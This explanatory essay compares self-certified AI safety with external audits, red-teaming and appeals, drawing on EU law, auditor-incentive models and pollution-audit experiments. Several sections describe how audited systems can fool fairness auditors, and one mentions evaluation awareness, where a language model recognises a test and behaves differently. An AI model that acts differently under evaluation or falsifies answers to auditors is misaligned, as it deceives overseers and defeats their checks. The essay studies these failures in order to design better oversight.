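# External audits, red-teaming and appeals as alternatives to self-certified AI safety

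## Self-certified safety and the three outside checks

In self-certification, a company that builds or uses an AI system declares, on its own evidence, that the system meets a safety rule or promise. Most safety claims about AI are self-certified. They cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, and simpler software that ranks job applicants, flags benefit claims as suspicious, prices insurance or removes posts from online platforms.

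Outsiders have three main ways to test a company's claim that its AI system is safe. In an external audit, an independent party examines the company's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. In an appeal, someone affected by an automated decision asks a person or body to review and change it. Each check finds failures that the others miss, so none can replace the others.

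### A developer that grades itself

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define the group by revenue and the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, uses performance instead and counts as frontier any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art.

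When a company certifies the safety of its own AI, its managers write a safety framework that names the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it promises if a model shows them. Staff then design and run the tests, judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, and publish a summary in the system card that accompanies the release. The company can rewrite a threshold if it becomes inconvenient. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, describing the standard practice at an October 2024 workshop: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

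Company staff know the system better than anyone else and can fix what they find before release. But Brundage and colleagues point to two weaknesses that remain even when everyone acts in good faith. Developers have trouble anticipating the risks their systems create outside the company. And the people who decide whether a model is too risky to release work for a firm that is also pursuing capability, speed and market position, which puts safety teams under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Readers of the published summary cannot see either problem. They cannot tell the exact test conditions or whether somebody softened or omitted a bad result.

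System cards often cite outside testers as well, which provides some evidence but does not make the card an audit. Developers who give outsiders non-public access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can shape the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Self-assessment as law: the EU's internal-control route

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes self-certification a legal procedure. Some of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas where a system can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including benefits, credit and some insurance), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider, roughly the company that develops it, must show that it meets the Act's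 requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider must do this by "internal control", with no outside assessor, in every area except biometrics.

The whole procedure fits into a few lines of *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
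3. It verifies that the design and development process, and its plans for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

The provider writes the documentation itself, so a mistake the writers missed the first time has a fair chance of getting through all three steps.

Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards written to match the law, or the common specifications that can stand in for them. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an organisation with official authority to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, which it then keeps under surveillance. The provider chooses the notified body, unless the system is meant for law enforcement, immigration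 or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case a public market surveillance authority takes the role. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment rules for the product. The European Commission can move the other seven areas to the notified-body route, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

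The requirements that providers would assess themselves against do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not cover Article 43, which contains the assessment procedure, so the procedure is formally in place but the requirements it assesses are not yet binding.

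The Act largely exempts older systems. The Omnibus keeps the rule that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and clarifies that providers may keep selling further units of the same type and model. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool already on sale to private employers in November 2027 need not go through even the self-assessment unless its maker later changes the design significantly.

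Regulators can still step in after a provider certifies its own system. For the systems under its own supervision, the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and fine a company for misleading answers. But self-certification changes who has to prove what. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They compare the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. Once a provider has declared its own system compliant, that burden falls in practice on a regulator or a rejected job applicant, even though the provider holds most of the evidence.

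### Who checks, and what the checking consists of

Quality managers in older industries sort checks by who carries them out. A first-party check comes from the company itself. A second-party check comes from a customer or partner with a stake in the product, as when a bank tests a model before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who is neither seller nor buyer.

Writers on AI disagree about which auditors count as third-party. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company under examination hires it, and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others it does not hire. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, allowing the audited company to pay the auditor. But they want disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and company, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly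 auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

The label "third-party" does not show who paid for an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, but the incentive it describes is easy to believe.

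Evaluation, verification and auditing are also different activities. Suppose a company claims that a filter stops its chatbot from helping anyone make a biological weapon. An evaluation measures how well the filter works, for example by sending the chatbot a thousand requests for such help and counting how many get past the filter. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that the filter was running in every product on the dates the company gave. An audit can draw on both. The auditor examines the company's records, technology and practices and reports whether they meet a stated criterion, such as the company's own policy, a law or an industry standard. If 12 of the 1,000 requests get through, that count is an evaluation result. Whether 12 is acceptable depends on the criterion, so the audit shows very little if the company chose the criterion after seeing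 the count.

Audits also differ in how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of this, called assurance levels. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice in AI, and say that at the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Much of that difference depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor can put inputs into a system and look at the outputs, as any user of ChatGPT does. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the code, the training data or the model's internal states. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it unmistakably shows the system's own behaviour and the same test works on differently built systems. They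 also concede that black-box access cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An auditor needs access to the company as well as the model to establish those things, for example through governance records or interviews with staff.

### Which failures each check can find

The division of labour among audits, red-teaming and appeals is easiest to see in an example, such as a welfare agency that uses software to flag possible fraud and suspend payments.

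An auditor might find that nobody has measured the error rate since the supplier retrained the model, or that caseworkers approve every flag within seconds although the agency promises human review in its policy. These failures of practice show up in records and interviews. An auditor will do worse when the criteria don't cover a problem, or when the records are false and the auditor cannot check them independently. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system around it changes.

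Red-teamers would test the same software by attacking it. They might show that a fraud ring can stay under the threshold by splitting its claims, or that a carefully worded document makes the system reveal other people's files. At the workshop that Stanford HAI reported, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, gave a real example of the second kind of attack, in which a model was made to reveal personal information from its training data. A successful attack is close to proof that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the outcome depends on the attackers' skill and time, and on whether they adapted their attack to the defence or just worked through a fixed list of prompts. Red-teaming also doesn't show how often the software wrongly suspends honest claimants in ordinary use.

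AI companies sometimes run red-teaming themselves. Microsoft has an internal red team, and OpenAI recruits outsiders into its own network. Red-teaming gives the public an independent reason to trust a company's safety claims only to the extent that people outside the company choose what to attack and can report what they find.

A claimant's payment might stop because the software tre
ats a one-off sum as monthly income. The auditor may never open her file, and no adversary was involved, but she knows at once that the decision is wrong. An appeal lets her challenge the decision and get it changed. Redress repairs the harm it did in the meantime, for example by paying the arrears and covering a late-rent charge. Both matter to all affected parties, meaning anyone who is the subject of an automated decision or bears its consequences, whether or not they use the system. But both depend on the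 person recognising the error. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her will not appeal, and neither will someone the system overpaid.

This is also why appeals cannot be relied on for the gravest risks. A benefits appeal works because a specific person notices a decision about them in time, an official has the authority to reverse it, and a late payment still has value. If someone used an AI system to help build a pathogen, there would be no decision about the victims to reverse. They might never learn that an AI system had played a part, and no ruling could undo the deaths. An agency can learn from a run of successful appeals that its software is faulty, but a disaster that happens once gives no such warning. Auditors and red-teamers have to check for that risk beforehand, though their work does not help a claimant who needs a benefits decision reversed in time to pay the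 rent.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

Companies should keep testing their own models even if outside checks replace self-certification. Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing than exists now, but they say it complements internal safety work and government regulation rather than replacing them. Company staff can test throughout development, when changes are easier to make, and only the company can repair its model. When government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, the developers fixed them.

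It is more useful to think of outside checks as replacing trust in the company's claims about its testing. The company still tests, but buyers, regulators and the public no longer have to take its word that the tests took place, were hard enough and came out well. Under the EU's internal control procedure, the provider both runs the tests and vouches for them. With a notified body, the provider still does most of the testing, but the body checks some of the provider's claims, though it starts from documents the provider wrote.

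Whether an outside check improves on self-certification depends on the outsider. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she worries about performative testing, in which a company tests to reassure the public rather than to find problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says organisations that undergo an assessment because the law demands it tend to do the minimum. Both could be right. An audit that the company could never have failed adds no evidence for the company's own safety claim.

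### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether these checks work is of very different kinds, and a strong result of one kind often doesn't answer the question that another kind would.

- Theory works out how auditors and companies would behave under given incentives and information. It can identify the conditions a check needs, but not whether those conditions hold anywhere.
- In field experiments, researchers change the rules for some real auditors or firms and not for others. With random assignment this is the best evidence about cause and effect. Applying a result from another industry to AI still takes a judgement about how alike the two are.
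- Controlled experiments put auditors or attackers to work on a system in which the researchers already know the flaw. That makes success measurable. The flaw, however, is one that somebody thought to plant.
- Observation of systems in use can establish that a hiring tool treats groups differently, or that companies ignore a rule. It is weaker on why.
- Case reports, including those by outsiders whom AI companies let in, give detail that nobody else has. They cannot give frequencies, and the company has usually agreed to the visit.
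- Legal texts establish what companies must do. Annex VI, for example, leaves entirely open how carefully any provider will read its own documentation.
- Administrative records count appeals and their outcomes. The usual figure is the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in favour of the person who appealed. A high rate may mean that the original decisions were poor, or only that people with strong cases are the ones who bother to appeal.

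## What theory says about when a check can be trusted

A clean report is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have got a worse one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor passes 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. If someone initially thought a system had a 50% chance of being safe, a pass should raise their estimate only to about 51%. If the auditor passed only 10% of unsafe systems, a pass should raise it to about 90%.

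An unsafe system can get a good report if the auditor has a reason to lie, the tests miss its failures by chance, or the company recognises the tests and handles them differently from ordinary use. Appeals miss errors because many people who receive wrong decisions never appeal. The figures in the worked examples below are invented to show the arithmetic.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

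Suppose an auditor finds that a company's system fails the standard. If she reports the failure, the company will hire someone else next year and she will lose 100 in future fees. If she writes a clean report, she keeps the fees, but a regulator may order a back-check (a second, independent measurement) and fine her 500 for lying. If the chance of a back-check is p, lying costs her 500p on average and honesty costs her 100, so honesty is cheaper only if p is above 100/500, or 20%.

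This assumes that the auditor cares only about money, that a back-check always exposes the lie and that the regulator always collects the fine. If back-checks expose only half of all lies, the regulator has to check more than 40% of reports. If her firm has only 200, the regulator can collect only 200 of a 500 fine, and the threshold rises to 50%. The threshold is lower if her conscience bothers her about lying, and higher if other clients are watching for lenient auditors, because one failing report then costs her their fees as well.

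Older industries have had the same incentive. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for a system of AI audits, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. It also cites research on car inspections, which found that owners who can choose their inspector pick the more lenient ones.

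Under random assignment, the regulator draws the auditor's name by lot and pays her from a common fund. The company can neither rehire her nor drop her, so a failing report costs her nothing in future fees. The threshold falls from 100/500 to 0/500, and any real chance of a back-check makes honesty the better choice. Without back-checks, lying would neither gain nor lose her money, but she would still have a reason to lie because a clean report is usually less work than a documented failure. The company could also bring the lost fee back in another form, such as a consulting contract the following year. Field evidence supports the basic argument. Auditors reported more truthfully when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the market for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

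For AI, Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, regulator-run funds and an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on these alternatives, and Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any one of them.

The 20% threshold also assumes a fixed back-check rate, but someone has to keep paying for the checks. Suppose a back-check costs the regulator 30, and exposing a false report is worth 300 to it. Checking is then worth the cost only if more than 10% of clean reports are false. If the regulator and the auditor respond to each other, they settle at a point where the regulator checks 20% of clean reports and 10% of clean reports are false. If lawmakers then double the fine to 1,000, the auditor's threshold drops to 10% and the regulator saves money by checking only 10% of clean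 reports, but 10% of clean reports are still false.

Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models AI oversight as a game between a solver and an auditor, derives the same pattern. In the laboratory experiments it reviews, higher penalties led to fewer inspections but also deterred cheating more than the theory predicts. So a larger fine probably helps, and would help more if the law fixed the back-check rate instead of leaving it to a regulator's yearly budget. The back-checks also have to include reports that found nothing wrong, because that is where an auditor would hide a failure.

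### What a clean run of tests shows

An honest auditor can still miss a failure by chance. If a system fails on a share p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all find no failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests with no failures, the bound is about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty.

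On a service with 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but 300 clean tests can't show that.

Even the 1% bound holds only under conditions that AI tests often don't meet. The tests must be independent. If an auditor writes ten questions and rewords each one thirty times, and the system passes or fails all versions of a question together, she has in effect run only ten tests, and the bound is 26%. Someone must also recognise each failure, which is hard when a wrong answer looks plausible. The system must stay the same after the test, and the test inputs must resemble what users will send.

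An attacker deliberately breaks the last condition. The failure rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one turns up in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Three hundred random tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the auditor's 1% bound will be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who finds one working prompt can send it a thousand times, succeed every time, and post it online for others to use.

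Random testing is a poor way to look for such a prompt, because an auditor would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting one. It is more useful to know how much skill, time and money an attacker would need to find it. Red-teamers try to measure that, but if they find nothing, there is no formula like 3/n for converting that result into a failure rate.

### When the company recognises the test

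The sampling argument also assumes that the company treats the auditor like any other user. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a search tool meant to help regulators and researchers track fraudulent advertisements. Meta reportedly monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. According to the report, this made the platform look cleaner to the regulators than it was, and Meta avoided the cost of checking ads systematically.

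Most formal work on this problem concerns fairness audits with black-box access. The standard measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The measure is easy to fake because it depends only on who gets a favourable decision, not on whether that decision was right.

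A simpler check is to make the company explain each decision to the person concerned. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes. A company's software can do the same. It makes the discriminatory decision, then builds a second rule that uses only lawful features and gives the same answer for this applicant, and presents that rule as the explanation. The explanation fits both her file and the decision, so she cannot detect the lie, and Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can from a single explanation. Many such rules exist, since half of all possible lawful rules give the required answer for any one applicant.

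Comparing cases can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns someone away and blames their shoes, but lets in someone else with the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people with the same lawful features but different decisions an "incoherent pair", and they prove that a discriminatory system always has at least one. In the worst case, finding one means trying every possible input.

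They also tried a realistic case, training 30 small neural networks on a German credit dataset and swapping four sensitive features between real customers' profiles. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped all four features, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and status. They estimate that a tester would need 160 clean pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that no swap changes the decision. By the formula for clean runs, those counts give 99.9% confidence, and about 110 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. A rejected applicant could not test that many pairs, though an auditor could.

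Even if an auditor sends thousands of queries and gets honest answers, the company can change its model after she leaves. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that the company must keep the answers she has seen but may change all the others. Suppose a group has 200 applicants, and the auditor queries 100 of them at random and finds 40 approvals. Her estimate of 40% is probably close. But the company can then change its decisions on the other 100, so the true rate could end up anywhere from 20%, if it rejects them all, to 70%, if it approves them all. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a stated error of the true rate whichever consistent model the company switches to.

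The auditor can do better than a random sample if she knows what kind of model the company uses. If a lender separates approvals from rejections with a straight line through income and debt, she can work out the decision for almost every applicant from a few well-chosen queries near the line. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible way to choose such queries, but it takes too much computation to use. They also describe a practical method that needs only somewhat more queries.

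Flexible models remove this advantage. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a model that can produce any pattern of answers. The answer for one applicant gives no information about the next, and they prove that no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. The gap can run from −1 to +1, a range of 2. After the audit, the range still open to the company is 2 minus the sum of the shares of the two groups that the auditor queried. If she queries 10% of both groups, the remaining range is 1.8. Reducing it to 0.1 would require querying 95% of both groups. Real models are less flexible, and in the experiments simple linear models trained on large datasets left the company little room to change the gap. But on two of the three datasets, the most flexible models left it close to the maximum range.

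Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, work out how far a company can always widen the gap in approval rates between two groups after an audit of limited size. The company would widen it most by approving the rejected members of the favoured group and rejecting the approved members of the other. Let N be the number of people whose decisions it could switch in this way, B the number of people the auditor can query and s the size of the larger group. Whichever people the auditor queries, the company can still widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s.

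Suppose a lender approves 600 of the 1,000 people in one group and 500 of the 1,000 in another, a gap of 10 points. The lender could widen the gap by switching its decisions on the 400 people it rejected in the first group and the 500 it approved in the second, so N is 900. If an auditor queries 300 of those 900, the lender can still switch the other 600, which widens the gap by 60 points to 70. Only an audit that covers all 900 reduces the guaranteed damage to zero. The proof assumes that the company can reshape its model without limit, and the gap widened by less when Verma and colleagues tried ordinary classifiers.

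A company that recognises the auditor's queries while answering them can hide a gap between two groups without changing its model. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, each answer moves one group's rate by half a point. Godinot and colleagues point out that the company can therefore hide a one-point gap by falsifying two answers.

An auditor can catch false answers if she has some idea of what honest ones look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which she collects the right answers to a set of cases herself and can flag the company if it disagrees with too many of them. She has to keep the set secret, because a company that knows what she regards as plausible can always find answers that look both plausible and fair.

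Secrecy helps only up to a point. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues on US census data and celebrity photographs, a simulated company could hide 10 to 20 points of unfairness. When they raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the amount it could hide fell to zero on one easy task, judging whether a celebrity was smiling. On the other tasks, it could still hide some. Honest models make more mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more wrong answers, and the company can hide falsified answers among them.

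An auditor can also hide which cases it checks. In the 2026 proposal by Godinot and colleagues, the company first labels a large pool of cases and commits to its labels. The auditor then reads a sample of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up a database entry without the owner learning which one. Because the company doesn't know which labels the auditor will read, it has to falsify many across the whole pool to cheat. This makes it more likely to be caught by a few cases whose true labels the auditor already has. In tests on three datasets, the chance of detection often roughly doubled, but it stayed very small on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of the pool.

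That comparison may make the method look better than it is. It assumes that a company falsifies enough answers to be 80% sure of passing, but the proof shows only that this number is sufficient, so fewer might be enough. A company could also label the whole pool with a separate, fairer model, and then only the cases with known answers could reveal the deception.

These are worst-case results about yes-or-no decisions, and they don't show how often companies cheat. Even if no one at the company cheats, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. An auditor's best defence is to send some queries through ordinary user accounts and return later with new ones, rather than rely on announced, one-off queries. Godinot and colleagues also conclude from their 2024 proof that regulators should get more than black-box access.

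### What appeals can correct

The legal economist Steven Shavell argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that appeals let society use what the losing party knows about a mistake. This is cheap because the higher tribunal rehears only some of the cases, so paying for appeals may be better than making every first hearing more thorough. The argument also explains why the losing party, not the tribunal, decides whether a case is heard again.

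This works if people who received wrong decisions appeal more often than people who received correct ones, and the cost of appealing can produce that difference. Suppose an appeal costs a claimant 50 in time and money, and winning is worth 400. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions that reach them and 10% of the correct ones. The expected gain from appealing is then 320 for a claimant with a wrong decision, who appeals, and 40 for a claimant with a correct one, who doesn't because the gain is less than the cost.

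Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's model in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. Shavell (1996) responded in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that the dispute is about his assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. The assumption matters because if judges reasoned that only people with good cases appeal, they could reverse every decision without reading the file, and then everyone would appeal.

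The assumption about what the claimant knows is weaker for automated decisions. The cost of 50 deters people who received a correct decision, but it also deters someone who received a wrong one and can't spare 50 or doesn't know that her chances are good. A letter containing only the words "your application was unsuccessful" may not give her enough information to see that there was a mistake.

A correction rate accounts for these losses. Suppose software makes 10,000 wrong decisions. In 60% of the cases, or 6,000, the people affected understand that something is wrong. They appeal 10% of those, or 600, and reviewers reverse 80% of the appeals, or 480. The process has corrected 4.8% of the errors, and 9,520 wrong decisions stand.

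An agency could truthfully report that its reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see. Training them better wouldn't help much, since even perfect reviewers would correct only 600 errors instead of 480. If 30% of the people who understood the error appealed, instead of 10%, the ordinary reviewers would correct 1,440. Suppose the appeal rate stayed at 10%, and another 400 people appealed against correct decisions and lost. The agency would then report 480 reversals in 1,000 appeals, or 48%, and nobody could work out from that published rate that 9,520 wrong decisions remained uncorrected. Finding out how many people actually appeal requires administrative records.

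The correction rate also leaves out errors that an appeals process prevents. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal makes officials decide better in the first place. If they can foresee which decisions people would challenge, they avoid those decisions and few appeals take place. But officials could also take less care because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Because software has no career to protect, the threat improves automated decisions only if reversals hurt the agency or company that can change the software.

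Easier appeals are not always better, either. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) finds that society should not use appeals where the chance of success is below some threshold, and that where the chance is in a middle range, the appeal court should first decide whether a case deserves a hearing.

### Checking as a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a broader worry, that an audit can satisfy a political demand simply by taking place, whether or not the auditor could have found anything. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (Power 1999) traces the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability and control.

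French lecture notes on Power's work, from Cnam's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, list among his premises a shift from checking a company's products to checking its control systems. Someone auditing an AI company this way would confirm that it has a testing policy, that the right manager signed the release form and that the file is complete. She might never query the model, so the company would learn to keep its files in order.

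Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* rejects Power's picture in its title. Power himself concludes, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), that accounting and auditing are "not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing".

Whether an audit can be trusted depends largely on how it is designed. An auditor has good reason to test the model herself if the regulator picks her at random, rechecks some of her clean reports and lets her choose queries the company can't predict. If the company hires her and the regulator asks only for a signed report, she has no financial reason to look beyond the company's documents.

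## Evidence from auditing in older industries

Until 2009, factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and the regulator's review of the audit reports was mostly a formality. These are almost exactly the conditions that theory warns about. Duflo and colleagues changed them for about half the factories in two industrial regions, then had the pollution measured independently. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI auditors, so the best evidence on what makes an auditor honest comes from pollution auditing.

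### The Gujarat experiment

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996. Each plant in the scheme must hire a certified audit firm every year. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards look strict. A firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams need recertification every two years, and the regulator can decertify an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

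Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plant managers said that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The old rules stayed in place for 240 plants. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

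- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

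Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot in chimney gases), but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious. The back-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply.

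| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The last row shows, in percentage points, how much more often auditors reported compliance than back-checks found it. The reform cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the assigned auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

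Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants assigned to them under the new scheme. Because the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, the results can't be explained only by more honest firms joining the scheme.

### Cleaner plants, for an uncertain reason

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, so a fifth of a standard deviation could be more than the entire legal limit of 30.

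This result is weaker than the one on honest reporting. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those furthest above the limits.

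The regulator's penalties probably explain why, since an honest report worried only the managers who expected the regulator to act on it. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

A second trial in Gujarat supports the same conclusion. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results from roughly doubling government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

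The main experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest. Every plant in the reformed group got all four, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes may also depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and keep lying if nobody checked her readings, and back-checks alone would still leave her a reason to please the plants that hire her.

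The assigned auditors reported pollution levels about 0.26 standard deviations higher when the bonus for accuracy began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers didn't randomise that change, so something else that affected those auditors at the start of the second year could have caused the increase. The Gujarat results also aren't evidence that random assignment would work without back-checks.

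### Who pays, in factories and bond markets

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, they recorded 8% fewer violations, a difference of about 0.6.

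An 8% difference is small compared with the one in Gujarat. This may be partly because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Factories sometimes paid, but they usually couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The study also had no back-checks. It counted the violations that auditors recorded, so the comparison wouldn't show whether they missed many violations regardless of who paid.

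Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations. Each extra course in auditing skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll, was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations per audit. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no detectable difference. These comparisons are between audits of the same factory, which removes fixed differences such as size or industry, but they are still correlations. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research across several industries, also finds that auditors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client or a chance to sell it other services.

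Credit ratings are a harder case because a rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, which nobody can promptly check by measurement. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

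Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved a company about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

But higher ratings can be at least as accurate as lower ones. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. A proposed explanation is that companies share more information with raters they have contracts with. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too pessimistic.

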